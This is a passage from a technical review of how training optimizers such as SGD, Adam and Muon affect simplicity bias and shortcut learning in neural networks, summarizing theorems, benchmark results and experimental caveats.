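The synthetic data in the theorems resembles Shah and colleagues' linear and 3-slab features, but with bell-shaped clusters instead of sharp edges. Negative examples form one cluster on the left, and positive examples form two on the right, at heights $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The horizontal gap between the classes is $\omega\mu$, and every cluster has the same spread $\sigma$ in both directions. With $\omega=2$, the negative cluster is centred at $(-1.25\mu,\,0)$ and the positive ones at $(0.75\mu,\,\pm\mu)$. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster.

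Vasudeva and colleagues prove two contrasting results about the solution that training reaches in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights, half of them +1 and half −1. Both results assume unlimited data and a linear loss, $-y f(x)$.

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ends with a straight boundary if $\omega\ge2$ and $\mu\ge0.8\sigma$. The horizontal push on each unit is strong enough to turn its weights steadily towards the horizontal axis. The weights of units with output weight +1 end up pointing right, and those of the other units end up pointing left. The network's output is then proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)=x_1$, so the vertical feature has no effect on it.

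**Sign descent** ends with a bent boundary if $\omega\ge2$ and $0.8\sigma\le\mu\le1.5\sigma$. A unit with output weight +1 moves equally far right and vertically at each step, so it ends up pointing along $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, depending on where it started. In a unit with output weight −1, the vertical weight overshoots zero and reverses at every step, so the unit ends up pointing left. With equal numbers of upward and downward units, the output near the boundary is proportional to

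$$(x_1+|x_2|)+2x_1 = 3x_1+|x_2|$$

The boundary is therefore $x_1=-|x_2|/3$, a V on its side that opens around the negative cluster.

Another theorem shows that this bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight one, but its conditions do not quite overlap with those of the sign-descent result. With equal spreads, it requires $\mu\ge0.8\omega\sigma$, which is at least $1.6\sigma$. The gap probably doesn't matter, because a direct calculation at $\omega=2$ and $\mu=1.5\sigma$ gives error rates of about 6% for the bent boundary and 8% for the straight one.

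The linear loss is a more serious limitation. Under this loss, an example's contribution to the gradient does not shrink once the network classifies it confidently, so the vanishing gradients that usually explain extreme simplicity bias cannot arise. The clusters also overlap, so using the vertical feature improves accuracy. The theorems therefore show that the update rule can determine whether a network uses a harder feature when it is helpful, but they do not show what happens when that feature is redundant.

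Vasudeva and colleagues also analyse a version with no spread, in which each feature alone predicts every label. At $\omega=2$, about 15% of the units end up pointing diagonally under gradient descent, compared with about 30% under sign descent or under Adam with both averages very long. Adam again uses the harder feature more, but gradient descent also uses it. A likely reason is that there are only two inputs, so a unit can start out active on just one of the positive clusters, and its gradient then points towards that cluster. In Shah and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, many noise inputs make each unit respond almost equally to both sides of the slab.

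In simulations with the usual cross-entropy loss and limited data, Adam still learned the more curved boundary, but its test accuracy was only about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher across the reported settings.

### Experiments on networks trained from scratch

The experiment closest to fully redundant data uses small MNIST images with a coloured patch in one corner. Zeros always have a red patch, and ones and twos always have a green one. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden units, then swapped the colours in the test images. Accuracy on those images was 66.6% after training with SGD and 86% with Adam. They also trained a linear classifier on the same data. The SGD network agreed with it on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

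Adam clearly reduced reliance on the patch, even with no conflicting examples in the training data. But SGD did not produce extreme simplicity bias here. A network that used only the patch would get every swapped image wrong, and the SGD network got two-thirds of them right. The digit may also not be much harder to learn than the patch, since telling a zero from a one or a two is easy. The experiment therefore shows that Adam can shift the balance between two fairly simple features, but not that it can make a network use a feature that SGD ignores completely.

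MNIST-CIFAR is a harder test. Vasudeva and colleagues trained two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, on versions in which the digit matched the label for 95% or 99% of the training images and the photograph always matched it. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Network and share of images where the digit is right | SGD | Adam | SGD, new last layer | Adam, new last layer |
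|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | 0.81% | 14.17% | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 0.24% | 9.60% | 59.25% | 82.68% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 60.42% | 71.37% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 47.60% | 69.11% |

Even in Adam's best case, the network got about 86% of the worst group wrong. With the digit replaced by a black square, worst-group accuracy was still only 20.63%, compared with 1.66% for SGD. At 99% agreement, Adam has no advantage in the original output, but it still has an advantage of 11 to 22 percentage points after the last layer is retrained. Adam therefore seems to improve what the network encodes much more reliably than what its output uses. The trend from 95% to 99% agreement gives little reason to expect Adam to change the output at 100%, though Vasudeva and colleagues don't report that case.

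Their third task uses inputs of fifty values, each +1 or −1. The harder feature depends on eight of them and equals +1 when

$$x_1+x_1x_2+\cdots+x_1x_2\cdots x_8\ge0$$

and −1 otherwise. It always gives the right label. The shortcut is a single other input that matches the label 90% of the time, and the remaining 41 inputs are irrelevant. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 10,000 examples and repeated the comparison with four kinds of starting weights. To measure encoding, they fitted a new last layer to the harder feature and computed the correlation between its answers and the true values, where 1 means perfect agreement.

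| Starting weights | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, Adam | Encoding of harder feature, SGD | Encoding of harder feature, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard size | 89.58% | 97.87% | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Normal, one-tenth size | 96.08% | 97.77% | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Normal, one-hundredth size | 95.00% | 98.13% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Uniform, software default | 95.61% | 97.29% | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Adam did better every time, but the main results quoted in the paper come from the first row, which has by far the largest gap in accuracy. With the other starting weights, the gap is about 2 to 3 points, and SGD's networks clearly use more than the shortcut, which alone would give only 90%. The gap widens again when the harder feature depends on nine inputs, with SGD reaching 83.47% and Adam 94.22% from the default starting weights.

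Networks trained with either optimizer learned the shortcut early. SGD's networks then gradually learned some of the harder feature while keeping the shortcut, whereas the shortcut largely disappeared from the activations of Adam's networks as they learned the harder feature. Equal step sizes alone would not explain this disappearance. The conflicting examples probably also matter, because they penalize a network for using the shortcut.

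Dragutinović and colleagues found a case where Adam does worse. They trained networks on digits with a bright pixel and tested them on digits without it. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Adam, even after they tuned the learning rate for each optimizer. When only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, SGD did better if the pixel was faint, but its performance suffered more than Adam's as the pixel became brighter. This fits the mechanism, because a faint pixel produces a weak gradient, so Adam gives the shortcut more influence by equalizing the steps.

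### Experiments on pretrained networks

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimizers on four benchmarks in which the shortcut sometimes fails. In Waterbirds, the networks classify birds, and the shortcut is the background. In CelebA, they classify hair colour in photographs, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, they judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, they judge whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet or large amounts of text, so these experiments test further training rather than training from random weights.

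The original comparison used small batches and a narrow search over training settings. The conference version adds larger batches and a wider search, and its results differ noticeably.

| Worst-group accuracy | SGD, small batches | Adam, small batches | SGD, large batches and wider search | Adam, large batches and wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95% | 73.44% | 74.35% | 76.04% |
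| CelebA | 67.64% | 68.19% | 67.56% | 77.22% |
| MultiNLI | 54.38% | 67.21% | 65.92% | 71.18% |
| CivilComments | 43.72% | 69.64% | 62.89% | 66.25% |

On CivilComments, Adam's lead over SGD fell from 26 points to 3. Batch size changed along with the hyperparameter search, so we can't tell from the table how much of the original lead came from poor tuning of SGD, but the drop is a good reason to distrust large gaps from narrow searches. The new 10-point lead on CelebA is also uncertain, because Adam's results there had a standard deviation of 8 points across runs. Adam's average accuracy on CelebA was 90.89%, lower than SGD's 93.74%.

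One detail of the wider search supports the proposed mechanism. The best values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were 0.5 or almost zero, much lower than the defaults. Lower values make Adam more like sign descent, the method in the main theorem.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

The argument depends on tuning, because an optimizer with a badly chosen learning rate can look more biased than it is. The comparison also depends on when training stops. If one network has fitted the conflicting examples and the other hasn't, the difference may only reflect how far each has progressed in training.

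| Experiment | Tuning reported | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters | one rate each: 0.1 for gradient descent, 0.0001 for Adam | similar training loss |
| Coloured patch | one rate each: 0.1 for SGD, 0.001 for Adam | training loss of 0.005 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | one starting rate each: 0.001 for SGD, 0.0001 for Adam | 500 epochs or convergence |
| Fifty-input task | best of several rates for each | lowest loss that both reached, and end of training |
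| Four benchmarks | search over rate, momentum and weight decay | best worst-group accuracy on validation data |

The fifty-input task has the best controls, and Adam does better than SGD there at matched loss with every kind of starting weights. MNIST-CIFAR has the weakest controls. Vasudeva and colleagues report neither a learning-rate search nor final training losses for it. Their SGD rate of 0.001 is one-fiftieth of the starting rate of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used on the redundant version, with momentum of 0.9. A larger rate might have raised SGD's worst-group accuracy. Closing the gap at 95% would take a large increase, but at 99% there is no gap in the original output.

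### Why Adam changed nothing in 2020

Shah and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam and RMSProp relied entirely on the simple feature, just as those trained with SGD did. How they measured this is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because their AUC is more sensitive to a weakly used feature than worst-group accuracy is.

Conflicting examples probably explain part of the difference in results. Shah and colleagues ran Adam only on redundant data, which has no conflicting examples. In Vasudeva and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR experiments, Adam's effect on the output nearly disappeared as conflicting examples fell from 5% to 1% of the data. But conflicting examples can't explain all of the difference, because the coloured-patch data has none and Adam still helped there.

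The features also differ in difficulty. Zeros and ones are much easier to tell apart than the two classes in a 7-slab feature. The gradients from the different slabs largely cancel, and what remains may be too noisy for Adam to amplify. Shah and colleagues also don't give the learning rate for their Adam runs, and their early stopping may have left a harder feature that grows slowly little time to develop.

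Shah and colleagues also randomly rotated their synthetic data, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues kept the features on separate inputs. Rotation affects Adam, which scales each coordinate separately, but it doesn't affect SGD in a fully connected network if the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

Consider sign descent on one hidden unit. Let $u$ be the direction of the linear feature and $s$ the direction of a slab, and let the downhill direction be proportional to $u+rs$, where $r$ is small because the slab's gradient is weak. If $u$ and $s$ are separate input axes, the weights move equally far along both. After a random rotation, both directions are spread across all $d$ inputs, and the sign of almost every coordinate depends on the much larger contribution from $u$. The average movements along the two directions are then approximately

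$$\text{along } u:\ \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},\qquad \text{along } s:\ \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

Their ratio is $r$, the same as for gradient descent. On average, the rotation removes the advantage that sign descent gave the slab. With fifty inputs, any particular rotation also adds some movement along the slab direction, typically about a tenth as large as the movement along $u$. The sign of this added movement is unrelated to the label.

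This explanation is an inference, because neither Shah and colleagues nor Vasudeva and colleagues compare Adam on rotated and unrotated versions of the same data. There is direct evidence that rotation affects Adam in general. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained GPT-2, a 125-million-parameter language model, significantly worse after the model's weight space was rotated. That experiment did not measure which features the model used.

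Other evidence counts somewhat against the explanation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also found that rotations make Adam less effective, and more so when they mix a larger part of the network. It concludes that Adam adapts very little among the weights leading into a single unit. Rotating the input data mixes only those weights, and only in the first layer, so it should probably do little damage. However, a language model's features may not line up with individual inputs, whereas the slabs would have before the rotation.

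### An experiment that could settle it

The simplest test is to repeat Shah and colleagues' optimizer sweep with and without the rotation, on otherwise identical data. The same networks could also be trained with 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% conflicting examples, using SGD, sign descent and Adam. Each optimizer would need an equally thorough search over learning rates, and the networks should be compared at the same training loss, both overall and on the conflicting examples. The scrambling test on fresh data would directly measure how much each network relies on the scrambled feature, using raw scores as well as accuracy.

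If networks trained with Adam use the slabs only on unrotated data, the rotation explains the 2020 result. If they use the slabs only when some examples conflict with the shortcut, Adam helps networks learn from the shortcut's failures but does not remove extreme simplicity bias on redundant data. If they don't use the slabs in any version, the difficulty of the slabs is the more likely explanation, and repeating the test with 3-slab features would check that. The experiment should also include very large batches, because noise between small batches could hide a weak gradient that Adam would otherwise amplify.

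## The view that the data decide which way a training choice works: the case from Muon

Adam strengthens whichever feature has the weaker gradient, and that feature may be the shortcut. Dragutinović and colleagues generalize from this, arguing that no optimizer is always better or worse at resisting shortcuts, because the outcome depends on how strong each feature is in the data. An optimizer that learns strong features first should resist a weak shortcut but adopt a strong one. One that learns all features at the same speed should pick up a weak shortcut sooner, but when the shortcut is strong, it should also learn the other features sooner.

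Their main example of the second kind is Muon, an optimizer from 2024 that became popular because it trains language models quickly. DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V4.

### How Muon changes the update

Most of a network's weights form matrices, one or more per layer. SGD and Adam treat such a matrix as a list of separate numbers, while Muon uses its structure. Let $G$ be the gradient for one weight matrix, combined with the gradients of recent steps. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts,

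$$G=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

where $v_k$ is a pattern in the layer's input, $u_k$ is a pattern in its output, and the singular value $s_k>0$ measures how strongly the gradient links the two. The input patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns. Muon sets every singular value to one:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\sum_k u_k v_k^\top$$

If the singular values are 4 and 0.01, SGD moves the weights 400 times as far along the first pattern as along the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both. Computing the exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. Theorists usually study spectral descent, a simplified version of Muon that uses the exact decomposition and only the current gradient.

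Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, equalizes the steps of individual weights, whereas Muon equalizes the steps along whole patterns. Rotating the inputs rotates the patterns $v_k$ but does not change the singular values, so Muon's updates rotate with the data. If rotation is the reason Adam ignored the slabs in Shah and colleagues' rotated data, Muon should not have that problem, and running it on the same data would be an easy test of the explanation. Muon could still fail for another reason, because it also amplifies weak patterns that are only noise.

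### One-by-one and parallel learning

The clearest theory concerns deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the network has two layers of matching size, and its small starting weights line up with the patterns in the data. Each pattern's strength in the network, $\theta$, then grows independently of the others, from near zero to a target $\lambda$. This target is a singular value of the matrix of average products of each output with each input.

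Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the equations for gradient flow and for spectral descent on the full training set, both with infinitely small steps:

$$\text{gradient flow: } \frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(\lambda-\theta),\qquad \text{spectral descent: } \frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt{\theta}\ \text{ until } \theta=\lambda$$

Under gradient flow, a small $\theta$ grows exponentially at rate $\lambda$, so strong patterns pull far ahead of weak ones. Under spectral descent, $\lambda$ has no effect on the speed and only determines where growth stops. From a starting strength $\theta_0$ below the target, the solutions are

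$$\theta(t)=\frac{\lambda}{1+(\lambda/\theta_0-1)e^{-\lambda t}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta(t)=\min\!\big((\sqrt{\theta_0}+t/2)^2,\ \lambda\big)$$

Take two features with target strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.01.

| Time | Gradient flow, strong feature | Gradient flow, weak feature | Spectral descent, strong feature | Spectral descent, weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
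| 2 | 3.53 | 0.07 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.99 | 0.17 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.36 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Gradient flow brings the strong feature to half its target at time 1.5 or so and the weak one at about 4.6. In between, the network hardly uses the weak feature. Spectral descent grows both equally until the weak feature reaches its target at 1.8, and the strong one reaches its target at 3.8. The two flows use different time units, so the table shows the order in which each learns the features but not which flow is faster.

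In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) found the same behavior in Muon. Muon learns the top patterns at the same rate, and they reach their targets in order from weakest to strongest. Gradient descent from small weights instead passes close to a series of saddle points, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss could still fall. At each saddle point, the network has learned some patterns but has not started learning the next.

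Both flows end at the same strengths, so in this theory the optimizer changes what a network has learned at a given moment, and finished networks differ only if training stops early. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) proves that spectral descent has an early advantage in a linear model where some classes are rare. Until spectral descent has fitted the rarest class, its loss on that class is lower than gradient flow's, and the gap grows at least in proportion to time.

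### A shortcut that gets brighter

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the idea in a nonlinear network with their digit-and-pixel images, in which the position of one bright pixel identifies the class. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs with batches of 64, using the best learning rate from a sweep for each optimizer. Every training image had the pixel in the correct position for its class, so there were no conflicting examples.

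They then tracked accuracy on ordinary test images and on digits without the pixel. With SGD, the two accuracies stayed close until accuracy on the bare digits peaked, which means the network was relying almost entirely on the digit. With Muon, they separated earlier, and the peak on bare digits was lower. When the pixel pointed to the wrong class, the trained SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the trained Muon network did the opposite. The SGD network still followed the digit more often after 100 epochs.

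Linear probes on the last hidden layer recovered both features perfectly throughout training, with either optimizer. The networks therefore both encoded the two features but differed in which ones their outputs used.

When Dragutinović and colleagues varied the brightness of the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on bare digits than Muon if the pixel was faint, but a lower one if it was bright. They explain the reversal by SGD's tendency to learn strong features first. In their account, the digit is the stronger feature while the pixel is faint, so learning it first keeps SGD from relying on the shortcut. Once the pixel is the stronger feature, the same tendency makes SGD rely on it, while Muon still learns the digit as well.

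This also helps explain earlier results in Muon's favour. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained a fully connected network on coloured digits whose colour matched the class 99% of the time. Accuracy on the digits whose colour didn't match rose much sooner with Muon than with momentum methods that normalize the whole step or take its sign. When they broke the images down into their main patterns, the dominant ones corresponded to colour and the weaker ones to the digit's shape, so the shortcut was strong, which is when Muon should help.

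On MNIST-CIFAR with 95% agreement between digit and label, a ResNet-34 trained with Muon also had higher worst-group accuracy than one trained with SGD throughout training, both before and after last-layer retraining. It ended up about level with one trained with Adam. Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on MultiNLI and CelebA as well, though Adam was slightly better than Muon on MultiNLI.

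The brightness experiment is good evidence that the ranking of optimizers can depend on the data. But it compares the optimizers' peak accuracy on bare digits, and only someone who already knew about the shortcut could stop training at that peak. Dragutinović and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon and mention none for SGD, so the update rule may not be the only thing that differed.

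### Strength and simplicity are different things

The pixel is about as simple as a feature can be under Shah and colleagues' definition, because a threshold on one input is enough to detect it. The shape of a digit needs a more complex boundary. Yet SGD relied more on the digit, even though the pixel always matched the label in the data. Dragutinović and colleagues' result is therefore a counterexample to the claim that gradient training always relies more on the feature with the simpler boundary. A likely reason is that a digit's strokes cover many pixels and so carry a much larger signal than a single pixel.

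In the linear theory, a feature's strength depends on how large it is, how often it appears and how closely it correlates linearly with the label. The 3-slab feature has no strength by this measure, because its positive and negative values cancel and its average product with the label is zero. A linear network therefore cannot use it under any optimizer. In Shah and colleagues' datasets with a linear feature, that feature is both the simplest and the strongest, so the experiments cannot separate the two properties.

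The theory differs from the case of redundant features in a second way. In its equations, every input pattern has its own output pattern. With two classes and labels of ±1, there is only one output, so the matrix of average products has a single row and a single nonzero singular value, however many features the data contain. On MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the photograph would belong to the same pattern and grow together instead of competing. Redundant features are also correlated, which violates the theory's assumption of uncorrelated inputs.

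Dragutinović and colleagues offer the singular values only as a mental model of feature learning. They draw hypothetical strength curves $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the digit and the pixel, and turn them into shares of influence on the output:

$$p_i(t)=\frac{s_i(t)}{\max\{S_i,\ s_1(t)+s_2(t)\}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the highest value that $s_i$ reaches during training. The resulting shares look much like the accuracies they measured for both SGD and Muon, but they chose the curves, so the resemblance is only suggestive. The linear theory also fails to predict the outcome of their experiment. With final strengths of 4 and 1, the formula gives shares of 80% and 20% whichever optimizer is used, whereas the real networks favoured different features depending on the optimizer.

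*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) provides a harder test of the idea that strength decides. Zhang and Liu trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on 8,192 synthetic examples with 3,124 inputs, most of them irrelevant, and searched over learning rates for each optimizer. In a voting task, the label is the majority of 17 independent signs, and the shortcut is one concentrated signal that matches the label about 90% of the time. In a pairs task, the label is the product of two signs, and the pair that counts is one of three, used in 60%, 30% and 10% of examples. The shortcut in this task matches the label about 65% of the time. In both tasks, the shortcut becomes useless at test time.

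| Test accuracy | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, conflicting examples | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Voting, all examples, shortcut removed | 80.4% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| Pairs, conflicting examples | 81.7% | 72.3% | 83.4% |
| Pairs, rarest pair | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Pairs, rarest pair, background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

Muon relied most on the shortcut in the voting task and least in the pairs task, so the ranking again depends on the data. Under the simple rule, the voting task should favour Muon because the shortcut is strong and each real vote is weak, but Muon did worst there. All three optimizers could learn the votes equally well once the shortcut was removed. In the pairs task, Muon's lead over SGD on conflicting examples is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may not be real. The tasks also differ in how reliable the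 shortcut is and how much irrelevant input there is, so the comparison doesn't show which property of the data matters.

The last two rows suggest that irrelevant inputs are one possible explanation. Muon led SGD by 12 points on the rarest pair. When Zhang and Liu froze the first-layer weights on the random background inputs at their starting values, the lead disappeared because SGD and Adam improved more than Muon did. The rule and the frequency of each pair stayed the same.

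In another task, which had no shortcut, networks trained with each of the three optimizers scored about 50% on the hardest half of the examples. Freezing the weights on irrelevant inputs raised this to between 68% and 71%, but blanking out those inputs after ordinary training did not help. A network can therefore miss a harder feature because it has fitted noise, even when no simpler feature is available.

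### Where learning in order helps

Dragutinović and colleagues also looked for tasks in which a preference for simple solutions helps. Their routing task, adapted from earlier work, has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network must map each number to a fixed vector that is the same for every destination. Each source has its own input matrix and each destination its own output matrix, with one shared 64-by-64 matrix between them.

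Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. A network will also get the other 35 right if it translates every source into one common code, but not if it learns each training combination separately. The network trained with SGD learned the common code and produced the right vectors for the untrained combinations. The one trained with spectral descent fitted the training combinations perfectly but did poorly on the rest. The shared matrix had a rank of about 4 after SGD, matching the number of patterns the task requires, and a much higher effective rank after spectral descent.

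Under gradient descent, a shared route probably comes to dominate because every training combination contributes to its gradient, so it grows faster than routes that serve a single combination. Spectral descent makes all the steps equal, which would remove this advantage and leave the outcome to depend on other things, such as the starting weights.

Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar failure with Muon itself in a small transformer that continues sequences of numbers arranged in a circle. During training, the sequences moved in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The SGD network also learned to continue sequences with steps of −2, which were absent from training, but the Muon network did not. The result held with three or four attention heads per layer. But SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization, added the usual fully connected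 layers or made the heads smaller. The experiment is weak evidence about language models because they normally have the first three of these features.

Both tasks show that slow, ordered learning can help a network find a rule that covers many cases, which is a benefit of simplicity bias. Neither task contains a shortcut, so they don't show how Muon would handle a harder feature that is redundant.

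### Small-batch noise under Muon

The equation for spectral descent assumes that every step uses the whole training set. Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise from small batches affects Muon differently from SGD. SGD's update is proportional to the gradient, so noise that averages to zero leaves the average update unchanged. Spectral descent keeps only the sign of the push on each pattern, but when the push is noisy, the average sign also depends on the size of the push.

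Let $a=\lambda-\theta$ be the distance that a pattern still has to grow, and let the noise have a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The average sign is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(a+\text{noise})]=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{a}{s}\quad\text{when } s \text{ is large}$$

| Distance still to grow | Average sign, $s=0.5$ | Average sign, $s=10$ |
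|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

With little noise, both patterns get almost the same push. With a lot of noise, the sign is wrong about a third of the time for the stronger pattern and nearly half the time for the weaker one, so the stronger pattern gets about four times the push, which is close to the ratio under ordinary gradient descent. The argument holds for any symmetric noise whose density is smooth and positive near zero, including some distributions with extreme outliers and infinite variance.

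Putting the average sign into the equation for spectral descent, and rescaling time, gives a smoothed flow for a network with $L$ layers:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta^{\,1-1/L}(\lambda-\theta)$$

With two layers, the first factor is $\sqrt\theta$. As the number of layers grows, this factor approaches $\theta$, and the equation becomes the one for gradient flow in a two-layer network. For the earlier example with strengths of 4 and 1, one can compare the two-layer networks by how much of the weak feature each has learned when the strong one is half learned, which doesn't depend on the time units.

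| Two-layer flow | Weak feature learned when the strong one is half complete |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 4% |
| Spectral descent with heavy noise | 23% |
| Spectral descent on the full training set | 100% |

Noise therefore restores the order but only part of the separation. Smaller starting weights don't close the gap either. As they approach zero, the first figure does too, but the second falls only to about 17%. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that their simulated two-layer smoothed flow still learns all the features at once, though at different speeds. But in real training on a small matrix problem, Muon with a batch size of one learned the patterns clearly one after another. They suspect their noise model, which treats all directions alike, misses some of the structure of real batch noise.

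They also tested whether noise changes the final solution. They used sign descent to recover a list of 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, from 40 examples. The network represented each coefficient as a product of 20 weights. When each step used the full training set, sign descent reached a low training loss but produced many wrong nonzero coefficients. With small batches or artificial noise, it found the five correct ones. When each coefficient was a product of only two weights, noise helped, but sign descent still did not fully recover them.

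For larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of patterns a weight matrix uses. They divided each singular value by the sum of all the singular values to get shares $p_i$, then computed $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

In a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches led to lower effective rank at all three learning rates. In the product of the matrices that control attention, effective rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 increased the total effective rank from 42,928 to 43,182, or 0.6%. When the learning rate was also raised in proportion, the increase was 0.3%. Both increases in the language model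 are tiny, though larger than the variation between runs.

The language model was trained on the same amount of text at every batch size, so the small-batch runs took four times as many steps. Some of the difference may come from the extra steps rather than the noise. More importantly, effective rank does not show which features a network relies on. A network that uses only the digit could have the same effective rank as one that uses only the photograph. These results support a link between batch size and the complexity of the weights under Muon, but they don't test whether small batches make a network ignore a harder feature.

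Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that ordinary small batches are enough. Their routing task used batches of 14 examples, and spectral descent still failed to find the shared code. In their pixel experiment, with batches of 64, networks trained with Muon still came to rely on the pixel earlier than those trained with SGD. Repeating the pixel experiment at several batch sizes, with the brightness fixed, would test the noise explanation directly.

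### The amount of training data

Besides the strength of the features, the number of examples can decide which one a network uses. Marty and colleagues make this precise with their description-length theory. For $N$ training examples, the preferred rule is the one with the smallest value of

$$C+N D$$

where $C$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained. A complex rule costs more once, while an unreliable rule costs more for every example. The switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex rule should therefore happen at

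$$N^*=\frac{C_{\text{complex}}-C_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}$$

If the complex rule is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, the dataset size at which the switch happens depends on how often the shortcut is right.

| Shortcut is right | Unexplained bits per label | Examples needed for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | about 1,200 |
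| 95% | 0.29 | about 3,500 |
| 99% | 0.08 | about 12,400 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

The theory thus predicts that a network trained on fully redundant data will keep relying on the simple feature, however many examples the data contain. More data would help only if some of the examples were ones where that feature gives the wrong answer.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to say whether the digit is at least 5. In one version, shape always gives the right answer and colour gives it 75% of the time. Marty and colleagues measured how much the networks relied on each feature by scrambling one feature at a time. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and networks trained on more relied on shape.

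In a second version, more data led networks to learn a shortcut. The digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, and colour alone was uninformative because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 patterns, and the pattern indicated which meaning of the colour applied. A network could predict every label by memorizing the patterns and combining them with the colour, but this shortcut would fail on images with new patterns. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on the shape because their preference for simple features kept them from learning the more complex shortcut, but with a large amount they switched to it.

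Across many variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed over gradually and used both features for a while.

The prediction depends partly on measurements of the networks themselves. To estimate a feature's complexity, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and added up their excess loss as the number of examples grew. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The theory predicts how features compete when they appear together, but it doesn't explain why one is easier to learn than another.

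The optimizer can still matter under this definition, because one that learns a harder feature from fewer examples would lower that feature's cost and make the network switch to it with less data. Marty and colleagues used only AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on networks with two hidden layers. Measuring the switching point with SGD and Muon on the same images would show how much an optimizer can make up for a lack of data.

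## Do larger learning rates help only when the simple feature sometimes fails?

Marty and colleagues' theory predicts that more training data helps only if the simple feature fails on some of it. The evidence suggests that the same is true of larger learning rates. Larger learning rates and smaller batches often make networks rely less on the simple feature, but the experiments that show this use data where the feature sometimes fails, and the two main explanations require such failures. A third explanation doesn't, but its proof covers only small networks trained with a squared loss.

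### Accuracy across learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues trained networks at many constant learning rates, usually stopping each run once the network classified every training example correctly. They tried higher rates until training diverged or test accuracy collapsed. In most of their test sets, the simple feature carries no information about the label, so a network that used only that feature would score about 10% with ten classes and 50% with two.

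Three of the datasets have ten classes. In Coloured MNIST, the shortcut is the digit's colour. Double MNIST shows two digits side by side. The left digit sets the label, and the brighter right digit is the shortcut. The third is a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. Another dataset is a two-class parity task whose input contains two strings of bits. The label depends on whether the longer string has an odd number of ones, and the shortcut is whether the shorter one does.

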